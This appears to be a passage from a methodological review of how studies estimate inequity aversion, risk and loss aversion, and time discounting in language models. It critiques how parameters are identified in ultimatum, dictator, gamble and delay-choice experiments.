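When β is above one half, the proposer's utility from an accepted offer rises with every extra dollar offered, so he offers half. When β is below one half, it falls, so he offers as little as he thinks the responder will accept. If he knows exactly how little that is, he makes the same offer whether β is 0.1 or 0.4. Offering more than half never makes sense under this utility function, because the responder is certain to accept an equal split.

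In practice the proposer has to guess which offers the responder will accept. Suppose a selfish proposer, with β = 0, thinks a responder will accept $3 out of $10 with a probability of 60 per cent, $4 with a probability of 80 per cent and $5 for certain. He expects to earn an average of 7 × 0.6 = $4.20 from the first offer, 6 × 0.8 = $4.80 from the second and $5 from the third. He therefore offers half, as a proposer with β = 0.9 would.

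So an offer below half shows that β is at most one half, while an offer of half is compatible with any β. Fehr and Schmidt learn a little more from human offers by assuming that proposers know the distribution of envy among responders, but they still get only three broad bands for β. The same assumption would not have narrowed β for Blanco and colleagues' subjects, because enough responders insisted on a high share that even a selfish proposer would have done best by offering half. Every β would therefore have led to the same offer.

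They could also check directly whether guilt and ultimatum offers were related, because the same people played both games. Of the 33 subjects with a β above one half, who should all have offered an equal split, 18 did, compared with 11 of the 26 with a lower β. The difference is not statistically significant. Inferring guilt from an ultimatum offer would have been unreliable even for these students, and nothing suggests that it works better for a language model.

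The offers themselves are the only remaining evidence for Ross and colleagues' guilt result. Four of the six models offered close to half on average, which could reflect fairness, caution or a habit of answering "half". GPT-4's average of 46 per cent may fall short of half only because of rounding. With whole dollars, a proposer who always splits equally and rounds down when the pool is odd offers 45.6 per cent on average over pools of two to ten dollars. However, this rule would also make the offered share vary more between pools than Ross and colleagues report, so the match could be a coincidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B offered more than half on average, which no combination of envy and guilt can explain.

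Corazzini and colleagues have the same problem. They estimate Gemma-7B's β at 0.542, which is one minus an average offer of about 46 per cent, and interpret it as a strong aversion to having an unfair advantage. Splitting equally and rounding down would give 0.544. They also emphasise that β is larger than α, which they present as an inversion of the human pattern. Since most of the α is rounding and the β measures something else, comparing them has no clear meaning. A β above α is also not especially unusual in people, since 23 of the 61 in Blanco and colleagues' sample had one.

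Corazzini and colleagues also told Gemma that it was a man or a woman and varied the sex of its partner. Average offers stayed between 46 and 48 per cent. The lowest offer Gemma accepted as responder averaged 1.52 dollars when it played a man and 1.46 dollars when it played a woman. These differences are tiny, though they don't depend on either formula.

### Dictator offers and the size of the guilt parameter

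The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, so it is better suited to measuring guilt, but its standard form gives only a coarse measure. The dictator's utility is the same expression as before, with a slope of 2β − 1, so the function predicts that he gives half if β is above one half and nothing if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the many people who give something in between refute this prediction. They suggest that guilt may grow faster than the gap does, which would make intermediate gifts possible, but the basic function does not include this.

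In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with a dictator game. The model offers the other player a share of the pot. If she accepts, she receives that share, and if she rejects it, the model keeps the whole pot. Some prompts addressed the model directly as a participant, some described the game from outside and asked it to play "Player A", and some asked it to advise Player A. Cook and colleagues collected about 120 answers from each model, across pots of different sizes.

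| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer in first person | Offer as Player A | Published guilt estimate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.0 |
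| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.7 |

The offers come from Cook and colleagues' regressions, for prompts that did not ask for a justification. The size of the pot made practically no difference to the offers, but the model's role made a very large difference for several models. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving almost nothing as an adviser but gave 44 per cent as Player A. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, its guilt parameter, β, is below one half as an adviser and probably above one half as Player A. Other changes of framing also affected the offers, including one that presented the division as a currency exchange, so a single β per model hides how much its offers vary with role and framing.

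Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They reach this result with a random utility model, in which options with higher utility are chosen more often, but not always. The possible offers go up in steps of a tenth of the pot, and the probability of an offer *p* is proportional to $e^{v(p)/\mu}$, where

$$v(p) = (1 - p) - \beta \max(1 - 2p,\, 0) - \alpha \max(2p - 1,\, 0)$$

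and μ measures how noisy the choices are. (Cook and colleagues swap the two letters, using α for guilt and β for envy, and print their estimates as logarithms. The values here are converted.)

This method uses every answer rather than an average or a switching point, but it can't produce the numbers in the last column of the table. As the offer rises, *v* changes at a rate of 2β − 1 below half and falls at a rate of 1 + 2α above half. The probabilities depend only on these two rates divided by μ. The data can therefore determine (2β − 1)/μ and (1 + 2α)/μ, but these two quantities aren't enough to solve for the three unknowns α, β and μ.

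The published estimates for Phi 4 are 1.48 for guilt, 1.82 for envy and 0.31 for noise. Values of 0.81, 0.24 and 0.10, respectively, predict the same offers with the same probabilities, apart from rounding. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of data of this kind could single out one set of values. Cook and colleagues report mostly small standard errors, but these would not show the problem if the fitting program reached the same solution each time.

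The ambiguity matters because nearly all published guilt estimates are above 1. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the models would destroy some of their own money to avoid having more than the other player, but none of the experiments gave them that option.

The claim that the models are more averse to being ahead than people are is better supported than the exact estimates. If envy cannot be negative, the ratio of the two rates gives a minimum value for β. This minimum is about 0.70 or higher for the eight models with a published estimate above 1. Cook and colleagues quote averages from a meta-analysis of human experiments that correspond to 0.42 and 0.49. Because of the swapped letters, it is unclear which of these is guilt, but both are well below 0.70. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same reasoning gives a β below one half. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered nothing,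 but its β must also be low.

The estimates of envy (α) are less reliable. A dictator ends up with less than the other player only if he gives away more than half, which he has no reason to do. In this experiment, α therefore depends entirely on how rarely the models gave away more than half, and it has little to do with the envy of a responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game.

The models may also not have understood that rejection could not hurt them. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by saying that offers of around 40 to 50 per cent are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained an offer of almost nothing as a bet that the other player would take something rather than nothing. Both arguments belong to the ultimatum game. In the game they were playing, the dictator would have kept the whole pot if the other player had rejected the offer. Such explanations are unreliable,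 but a model that had mistaken the game for the ultimatum game would be expected to make these mistakes.

Cook and colleagues ran a control in which the second player chooses which share to take, so an equal split is the best choice even for a selfish first player. Nearly all the models offered about half. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that answers "half" to every question about sharing would do the same.

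Multiplying the dictator's gifts would give a much better measure of β. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a version of the dictator game in which the other player receives four dollars for every dollar the dictator gives up. Each dollar given then narrows the gap by five dollars instead of two, so under the Fehr-Schmidt function giving is worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 0.2. A model that gives nothing in the ordinary game but 20 dollars out of 100 in this one, which leaves both players with 80, has a β between 0.2 and 0.5. Using more multipliers would narrow the range further. It would also separate guilt from noise in a random utility model, because utility would no longer change at the same rate in every question. Blanco and colleagues' list of 21 choices would also measure β better, and is easy to write as a prompt.

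### Higher stakes and different partners

Araujo and Uhlig do not fit a utility function to their ultimatum offers, so the problems with β do not affect their results. They varied the size of the pool, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the partner was a human or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times and kept only complete answers in which the two shares added up to the pool.

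On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent of the pool, Gemma 3 offered 23, DeepSeek-R1 33, Llama 3.3 70B 44, Mistral 7B 62 and Llama 3.2 3B 68. These offers vary too widely to generalise about how generous language models are. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with the human average of 40 per cent and found that only one matched it.

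Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has gone too far. But in many of the explanations that came with the offers, the models described rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, suggested keeping one dollar and giving away nine. Some explanations also contain mistakes about the game, such as the claim that an overly generous split is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two models with the highest average offers are also the smallest in the study, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Poor strategic reasoning would explain their offers at least as well as altruism.

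Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the pool was larger. Llama 3.2's offers fell most, by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change with the stakes, and Gemma 3 offered a larger share on average. These shifts do not fit a Fehr-Schmidt function with fixed parameters unless the models also expected responders to react differently to larger sums, because doubling every payoff in that function doubles every utility and leaves the best share unchanged. Human proposers are steadier. In an Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, the share of offers between 40 and 50 per cent fell from 66 to 57 per cent when the pool grew fivefold, to about three months' income.

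DeepSeek-R1 gives the clearest sign that an ultimatum offer can conceal the motive behind it. When it played for itself against a human, it offered about half at every stake. Against another AI, its offers fell from about 54 per cent at a stake of $10 to about 6 per cent at $10,000. An offer of 6 per cent implies a guilt parameter, β, below one half. If β were the same for both kinds of partner, the model's equal splits with humans would come from an expectation that humans reject low offers. Alternatively, β may depend on the partner. A dictator game with the same two partners could distinguish between these explanations, because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

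Whether a model played for itself or advised a person affected its offers as much as who the partner was. Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 90 per cent of a ten-dollar pool when it played for itself against another AI, but advised people to offer about 20 per cent. GPT-5 mini's offers were also lower when it was an adviser. It offered about 18 per cent on average when it played for itself against a human, but suggested about 4 per cent when it advised a person facing another person.

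The recommended offer is close to what one *homo economicus* would make to another, but it is too low for human responders. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, about seven in ten would reject it, and even a completely selfish proposer should offer them at least a third of the total.

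## Gambles: measuring risk aversion, loss aversion and distorted probabilities

A gamble involves no other player, so a subject's choice can't depend on how she expects a responder to react, but it can still have several causes. Someone who prefers a sure 40 dollars to an even chance of 100 may value the second 50 dollars less than the first, or she may treat an even chance as less than even. If the gamble can also lose money, she may dislike losing more than she likes winning. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in the 1970s, has a separate parameter for each of these causes.

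### The value function and the weighting function

Most work on language models uses some variant of the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to their 25 graduate students. A value function converts a gain or loss *x* into a number:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the change from the subject's starting point, not total wealth. The curvatures *a* and *b* control how quickly each extra dollar gained or lost matters less. The median student had a curvature of 0.88 for both gains and losses, so a gain of 200 dollars was worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of 100. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of every loss, and its median was 2.25.

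A weighting function then converts each stated probability *p* into the weight it carries in the choice:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 13 per cent, a 50 per cent chance gets 42 per cent and a 95 per cent chance gets 79 per cent.

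If a gamble's two outcomes are both gains or both losses, the gamble's utility is *w*(*p*)*v*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*p*))*v*(*y*), where *x* is the outcome further from zero, *p* is its probability and *y* is the other outcome. If one outcome is a gain and the other a loss, the gain's weight comes from the weighting function for gains and the loss's weight from the one for losses.

The next table gives the students' median certainty equivalents for gambles that pay or cost either 100 dollars or nothing.

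| Chance of the 100 dollars | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, gain | Certainty equivalent, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14 | −8 |
| 50% | 50 | 36 | −42 |
| 95% | 95 | 78 | −84 |

The same people overpaid for a small chance of winning and undervalued a large one. With losses they did the opposite, accepting a sure loss of 8 dollars to avoid a 5 per cent risk of a larger one but gambling when a loss was likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this complete pattern. Describing a person or a model as "risk-averse" is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of gamble. Tversky and Kahneman also found that a student's caution in one kind of gamble hardly predicted her caution in the others, and concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion.

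They were also wary of their parameter estimates and put more trust in the pattern of choices, because a fit tests the particular formula along with the theory behind it. The median parameters predict a certainty equivalent of 37 dollars for the even chance of winning 100, close to the observed 36, but only about 10 dollars for the 5 per cent chance, where the students' median was 14.

### From a list of sure amounts to a parameter

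Once the lists of sure amounts have produced a certainty equivalent for each gamble, a program fits the parameters by nonlinear regression. It starts with a guess at their values, calculates the certainty equivalent this implies for each gamble, and adds up the squared differences from the observed ones. It then adjusts the guess repeatedly until the total stops falling.

The gambles have to vary for this to work. If the only outcomes are *x* and nothing, the predicted certainty equivalent for a gain is

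$$c = x \cdot w(p)^{1/a}$$

so a single answer cannot separate curvature from probability weighting. A student who values an even chance of 100 dollars at 36 may have a curvature of 0.68 and no distortion, or no curvature and a weight of 0.36 for an even chance. Other probabilities help to decide between them. A curvature below 1 pushes the certainty equivalent under the expected value at every probability, so it can't explain why the same student would pay 14 dollars for a 5 per cent chance.

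The gamble in Ross and colleagues' published prompt, a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 90 per cent chance of losing 100, shows how much depends on the list. The expected value, which the prompt states, is −95 dollars. For a person with the median parameters, *w*(0.9) is 0.775, and the sure loss *c* that she finds equally bad satisfies

$$c^{0.88} = 0.775 \times 100^{0.88} + 0.225 \times 50^{0.88} \approx 51.6$$

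which gives a certainty equivalent of about −88.40 dollars. The actual median among the students was −85.

A typical human and a perfect maximiser of expected money would both accept the sure loss of 82.29 dollars and reject the sure loss of 100 dollars, the two largest on the list. They would answer all seven comparisons identically, so we cannot use this list to distinguish them.

The amounts lie close together near 50 dollars and far apart near 100. If the same seven amounts are offered as sure losses against an even chance of losing 50 or 100 dollars, the expected value (−75) and the students' median (−71) again fall into the same gap, between 70.23 and 82.29. They fall into different gaps only when the larger loss has a 10 per cent chance, which gives an expected value of −55 and a median of −59. The list is therefore worst at separating human answers from the expected value when the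 larger loss is likely, which is where people prefer the gamble to a sure loss of its expected value.

Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem with their second list. Seven evenly spaced amounts between 82.29 and 100 would be about three dollars apart, close enough to distinguish 88 from 95. Ross and colleagues describe only one list per gamble, in which case the four-dollar error from taking the midpoint would make a model that maximises expected money look slightly biased, as if it gave the 90 per cent chance a weight of only 82 per cent.

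Their formula may add another error. They write the utility of an outcome as *v*(*x*) multiplied by *w*(*p*), which suggests that each outcome gets its own weight and the results are added up. With the human parameters for losses, the weights for 90 and 10 per cent then sum to only 0.945, and the predicted certainty equivalent of the gamble becomes −85.07 instead of −88.40. The flaw is clearer in a gamble that loses 99 dollars with 10 per cent probability and 100 with 90 per cent. Separate weights would value it like a sure loss of about 94 dollars, even though it always loses at least 99. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version makes the two weights add up to 1 for such gambles, which avoids this problem.

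### Why loss aversion needs gambles with both gains and losses

Loss aversion did not appear in the calculation of −88.40. It multiplies the value of the sure loss and of both outcomes of the gamble, so it cancels:

$$-\lambda c^{b} = -\lambda\left[w(p)\,100^{b} + (1-w(p))\,50^{b}\right]$$

Certainty equivalents identify the loss-aversion parameter λ only if some of the gambles mix gains with losses. λ doesn't affect how people value a gamble that contains only gains, so two people who differ only in λ, one with a value of 1 and the other with 10, would give the same certainty equivalent for it.

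Tversky and Kahneman therefore added eight problems to their 56 gambles that involved only gains or only losses. In four of the added problems, students were given a possible loss and stated how large an equally likely win would have to be for them to accept the gamble. The median answers were $61 for a possible loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

These answers suggest that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, but the exact λ depends on the rest of the formula. If value is proportional to money and probabilities are undistorted, the answer of 202 dollars gives a λ of 2.02. With the median curvature and weighting from 1992, the same answer gives about 1.72. All the median parameters together, including the λ of 2.25, predict a required win of about 274 dollars. Small differences in λ between studies that use different formulas are therefore weak evidence that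 loss aversion differs.

Ross and colleagues fitted their function to 56 settings, which is the number of unmixed gambles (those with only gains or only losses) in the 1992 experiment. Their text also mentions mixed gambles, so it is unclear whether the fit included any. If it didn't, every value of the loss-aversion parameter λ would fit the answers equally well. The high R² values they report, 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo, don't rule this out, because changing λ would leave them the same. Their finding that these two models are less loss-averse than people is therefore unreliable.

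### Fitting the choices directly

Many later studies skip certainty equivalents. They present pairs of options and fit a random utility model to the individual choices, with the probability of choosing option A over option B given by

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)/\mu}}$$

As in the dictator game, a larger μ means noisier choices. This method can use inconsistent answers that the list method would reject, and it doesn't need a clean switching point. It also measures how consistent the answers are.

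Noise, however, makes λ hard to estimate when both options contain only losses. λ then multiplies the whole difference in utility, so we can estimate only the ratio λ/μ from the data. A subject who chooses very consistently among losses could be highly loss-averse or just have a low μ. Adding choices between gains lets us estimate μ separately, but only if we assume that the subject is equally noisy with gains and losses.

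Ge and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They used three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

- a 33 per cent chance of 100 dollars, or a 34 per cent chance of 96;
- an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 dollars, or 3,500 for certain;
- a 10 per cent chance of 7 dollars, or a 20 per cent chance of 4.

None of these choices puts a gain against a loss. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model with a single noise parameter, the loss-aversion parameter λ was 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the lowest and highest values the program allowed. For their human subjects it was 66. Ge and colleagues rightly preferred a second model, which drops λ and estimates noise separately for gains and losses. They suggest using the ratio of the two noise estimates as a proxy for loss aversion. But the ratio only compares how consistently a subject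 chooses with gains and with losses. A subject could be equally consistent in both and still refuse every gamble that might lose money.

Very consistent choices also make the other parameters hard to estimate. For GPT-5.1, Ge and colleagues report a curvature of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 in their main results, which would normally mean mild risk aversion and some overweighting of small probabilities. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals for the same model run from 1.28 to 1.35 for curvature and from 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, which would mean the reverse. The estimates lie outside their own intervals because very different parameters can produce the same choices. Both sets of values favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, as would an agent with no curvature or distortion. Three pairs are too few to distinguish between these descriptions, however many times the model answers.

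### The GPT-4 generation

The earliest results conflict, even for a single model. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 (June 2023) and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) did not distort the probabilities of gains and were less risk-averse about gains than people. With losses, GPT-4 avoided risk, whereas GPT-4 Turbo took risks, as people do, and distorted probabilities more than people do. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied.

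*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro 300 times each on three lists of paired lotteries adapted from an experiment in Vietnam. Two lists contained only gains. The third mixed gains and losses, which makes it possible to estimate the loss-aversion parameter λ.

Jia and colleagues also estimate the parameters differently. The option chosen before a switching point must have the higher utility there, and the other option must have the higher utility after it. These conditions rule out some combinations of parameters. Jia and colleagues keep the range of values that fits every switch and report its midpoint. This makes clear that a switching point gives a range, but the midpoint doesn't show how wide the range is.

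All three models were risk-averse about gains. GPT-4 Turbo was the most risk-averse and the least loss-averse, while Claude 3 Opus was the least risk-averse and the most loss-averse. Claude overweighted small probabilities, as people do. GPT-4 Turbo underweighted them, so Jia and colleagues are generous in describing the models as broadly human-like.

For GPT-4 Turbo, this contradicts Ross and colleagues, who found little risk aversion and no probability distortion for gains. One likely reason is that their prompt stated the expected value. Comparing a gamble with sure amounts was also probably easier for the model than comparing two lotteries, and the studies used different weighting functions. There isn't enough evidence to tell which difference mattered most.

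The estimates were also unstable within Jia and colleagues' own study. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo a persona prompt, which told it to answer as a person with characteristics such as a certain age, sex and education, its risk aversion fell sharply and it began to overweight small probabilities. Gemini became more cautious and moved from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. These shifts appeared even though the personas were random mixtures of characteristics. Jia and colleagues also report effects of particular characteristics. For example, Claude made more cautious choices when answering as a disabled person. They tested many characteristics on three parameters and three models, so some of these effects probably arose by chance.

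*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed one company's models over a longer period. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and saw the result after every choice. The comparison group was 747 people with an average age of 21.

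GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss-averse as people, and GPT-4.1 was less so. GPT-4.1 gave losses no more weight than gains, and perhaps slightly less. Choices also became steadily less noisy from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as noisy as the human subjects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were less noisy.

GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did overall, so the gambling rate alone would not show that it differed from them in loss aversion. λ may have fallen because newer models follow the instructions better, rather than because they weigh losses differently. The instructions were to maximise total points, and a subject who follows them literally should not be loss-averse. The human subjects had the same goal, and a bonus that depended on their performance, but they still gave losses extra weight.

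### Reasoning models and conversational models

The kind of training a model received is more informative than its release date. Ge and colleagues compared conversational models with models trained to reason before they answer, and gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States. They then measured the correlation between any two subjects' choices across all the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

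The answers of the study's leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that always maximises the expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither group resembled people, as even the closest match to the human answers, Claude Haiku, had a correlation of only 0.42. A model that fails to maximise expected value is therefore not necessarily a good stand-in for human subjects.

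The human answers had a correlation of 0.14 with the maximising agent's, but this overstates how irrational people are. Ge and colleagues suspect that the correlation is low largely because they chose gambles that resemble classic examples of human bias. Some mistakes also cost little. The first pair of options has expected values of $33 and $32.64, so picking the worse one costs 36 cents on average.

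In this experiment, switching from gains to losses had little effect on the reasoning models but a large effect on the conversational ones, which were more sensitive to the switch than people were. This counts somewhat against the idea that sensitivity to framing is a human trait that models absorb from human text.

Pairs of open-weight models provide the best evidence about the cause, because the two models in each pair come from the same family and are similar in size. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the version trained in mathematical reasoning was much closer to the maximising agent than the conversational version. Ge and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3. The difference was already there after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and later stages did not change it systematically. The conversational 7B version was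 itself built from an early reasoning version, so conversational training seems to have undone part of the effect.

The comparison still does not show whether reasoning training changes what a model would choose immediately. Even if the prompt asks only for "A" or "B", a reasoning model works through the problem before it answers, while a conversational model answers at once. The two groups therefore differ in how much they calculate before answering as well as in their training.

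In another part of the experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, so a model had to average two lists of numbers to compare expected values. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the maximising agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved further away. The conversational models and nearly all the smaller open-weight reasoning models moved much further away. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text does not explain the decline.

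The histories also produced better parameter estimates, because the fit used 48 different questions instead of six. For GPT-5.1, the estimated curvature was 1.01 and γ was 0.99, both with narrow intervals around 1. These estimates are much stronger evidence that the model maximises expected value than the unstable ones from the stated probabilities.

### Loss aversion in nine models from 2024 to 2026

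A good test of loss aversion needs many gambles that mix gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran such a test in June 2026. Nine models each completed 30 runs of 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes of up to 12 pounds. In a third of the choices, the gamble could bring a win or a loss, and the sure amount was zero. Marks and Vollberg used only these mixed gambles to estimate loss aversion (λ).

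The right-hand column of the table shows how large a win each model would need, given its fitted parameters, to be indifferent about taking a gamble with an even chance of losing five pounds. This figure is easier to compare than λ because it accounts for the curvature.

| Model | Loss aversion (λ) | Win needed to balance a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.6 |
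| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.7 |

The students in 1992 needed a possible gain of about twice the possible loss to accept a gamble. For seven of the nine models, the gain had to be between 3 and 13 per cent larger than the loss.

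The estimates for the two exceptions are the least reliable in the table. GPT-4o mini took the gamble in 54 per cent of the choices where the gamble had the lower expected value, so its choices tracked the payoffs poorly. Llama 4 Maverick took only 32 per cent of the gambles with the higher expected value and 23 per cent of those with the lower, and none of the formulas fitted its choices well. A general reluctance to gamble, whatever the payoffs, describes this model at least as well as the moderate loss aversion suggested by its λ of 1.59.

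By contrast, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and the two GPT-5 models took at least 94 per cent of the gambles whose expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 per cent of those whose expected value was lower. When the two were equal, most models usually chose the sure amount.

This habit of breaking ties towards certainty can look like loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decide whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by given percentages. In three of the six versions, the models made identical choices, never buying when the possible rise equalled the possible fall and otherwise following the expected value. The fitted λ was 1.106, with a confidence interval from 1.101 to 1.115.

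The experiment can't measure λ that precisely. When the rise was larger than the fall, it was at least 1.11 times as large, for example 10 per cent against 9. If value is proportional to money, every λ above 1 and below 1.11 predicts the same choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret λ when the fitted formula predicts at least 98 per cent of a model's choices. As models become more consistent, more of them will reach this threshold, and researchers will need gambles with much smaller differences between gains and losses.

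### Calculation and preference

Newer models probably come closer to expected value largely because they calculate it. This would explain why reasoning models come closer than conversational ones, and why models do worse when they have to work from a long history of payoffs. The early OpenAI models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study also came closer to risk neutrality when the format made calculation easier. Several conversational models that saw payoff histories made much more consistent choices about losses than about gains, or the reverse. If these models simply preferred expected value, harder arithmetic should have produced random errors rather than this difference.

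A model's preference is less clear once it has done the calculation. In prospect theory, a curvature of 1 means the hundredth dollar matters as much as the first. For a language model, the same estimate may mean only that it treats a question with prizes and percentages as a maths exercise, where the correct answer is the gamble with the higher expected value. The prompt usually gives it no reason to do anything else, since it doesn't specify who will receive the money or what the recipient needs it for.

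One way to separate these readings is to change the gamble without making the arithmetic harder. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes, which made GPT-5.6 Sol more cautious. The multiplication was no harder, so the model's willingness to follow the result must have changed.

Marks and Vollberg instead asked the models to rate how good or bad a win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, without claiming that the models feel anything. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models gave gains more weight than equal losses, and even small sums got strong ratings. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale and equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A value function fitted to these ratings would imply that it is strongly loss-tolerant, but in its choices it required slightly more than a pound of possible winnings for each pound at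 risk. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. A value function can therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt contains one amount or several.

Choices between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value may be the most direct evidence of a preference, because expected value gives no reason to choose either. Most of the nine models took the sure amount in these ties. A person with an ordinary concave utility function would do the same, but she would also give up a little expected money for certainty. A model that takes the option with the higher expected value, and the sure amount if they are equal, would give up none. No smooth utility function describes that rule exactly. Choices within a few pence of a tie can help to show which description is right, and Marks and Vollberg's grid of amounts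 allowed some, such as an even chance of 2.50 pounds against a sure 1.20. The five models that followed expected value most closely refused fewer than 6 per cent of the gambles worth more than the sure amount, so they rarely gave up money for certainty, but those refusals may have been concentrated in the closest choices.

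## Money now or later: measuring how models discount delay

Choices between money now and money later are harder to score than gambles. A gamble's expected value can be calculated from the numbers in the prompt, but the value today of a later payment also depends on an interest rate, which the prompt usually leaves out. Researchers therefore begin by describing a subject's choices with a discount curve, which shows, for each delay, the immediate sum that the subject values as much as the later payment.

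### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

In the standard economic model, every month of delay takes the same percentage off the value of a payment. A sum *x* that arrives after a delay *d* is worth

$$V = \frac{x}{(1+r)^{d}}$$

where *r* is the discount rate per period. This is exponential discounting, and it is compound interest run backwards. In 1981 Richard Thaler was among the first behavioural economists to suggest that people follow a different curve, the hyperbolic one:

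$$V = \frac{x}{1+kd}$$

Under this formula the first months of delay cost a large percentage of the value and later months cost less and less.

If a subject is indifferent between 920 dollars now and 1,000 dollars in a month, then 1 + *k* = 1,000/920, so *k* is about 0.087 per month. The exponential rate *r* is also 0.087, because the two formulas agree after one period, though they diverge at longer delays.

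| Delay | Hyperbolic value of $1,000 | Exponential value | Value at 5% annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $920 | $920 | $996 |
| 12 months | $489 | $368 | $952 |
| 5 years | $161 | $7 | $784 |
| 50 years | $19 | less than a cent | $87 |

Hyperbolic discounting can make a subject reverse her decision. She might be offered $940 in twelve months or $1,000 in thirteen. These are worth $460 and $469 to her today, so she plans to wait for the $1,000. A year later she faces the same amounts, but the $940 is available now and the $1,000 in a month. The $1,000 is now worth only $920 to her, so she takes the $940. An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, because the extra month lowers the value by 8 per cent whether it starts today or in a year.

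The prediction assumes that she measures every delay from the moment of choosing. A researcher can test a language model for the same pattern by asking about each pair of dates in a separate prompt. In most of the experiments below, one option always pays immediately, so the results can show the shape of the discount curve but not a preference reversal.

### Three models that discounted steeply

Ross and colleagues took both the design of their waiting game and the human data for comparison from the psychologists Rachlin, Raineri and Cross (1991). For each model, they used regression to find the *k* whose curve best fits the switching points across the delays.

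Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023 and early 2024, passed the competence test. All three discounted more steeply than the human subjects. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4 (R² = 0.99) and GPT-4 Turbo (R² = 0.97) closely. For Gemini (R² = 0.57), it left 43 per cent of the variation in the switching points unexplained, so a single *k* describes that model badly even though it passed the test.

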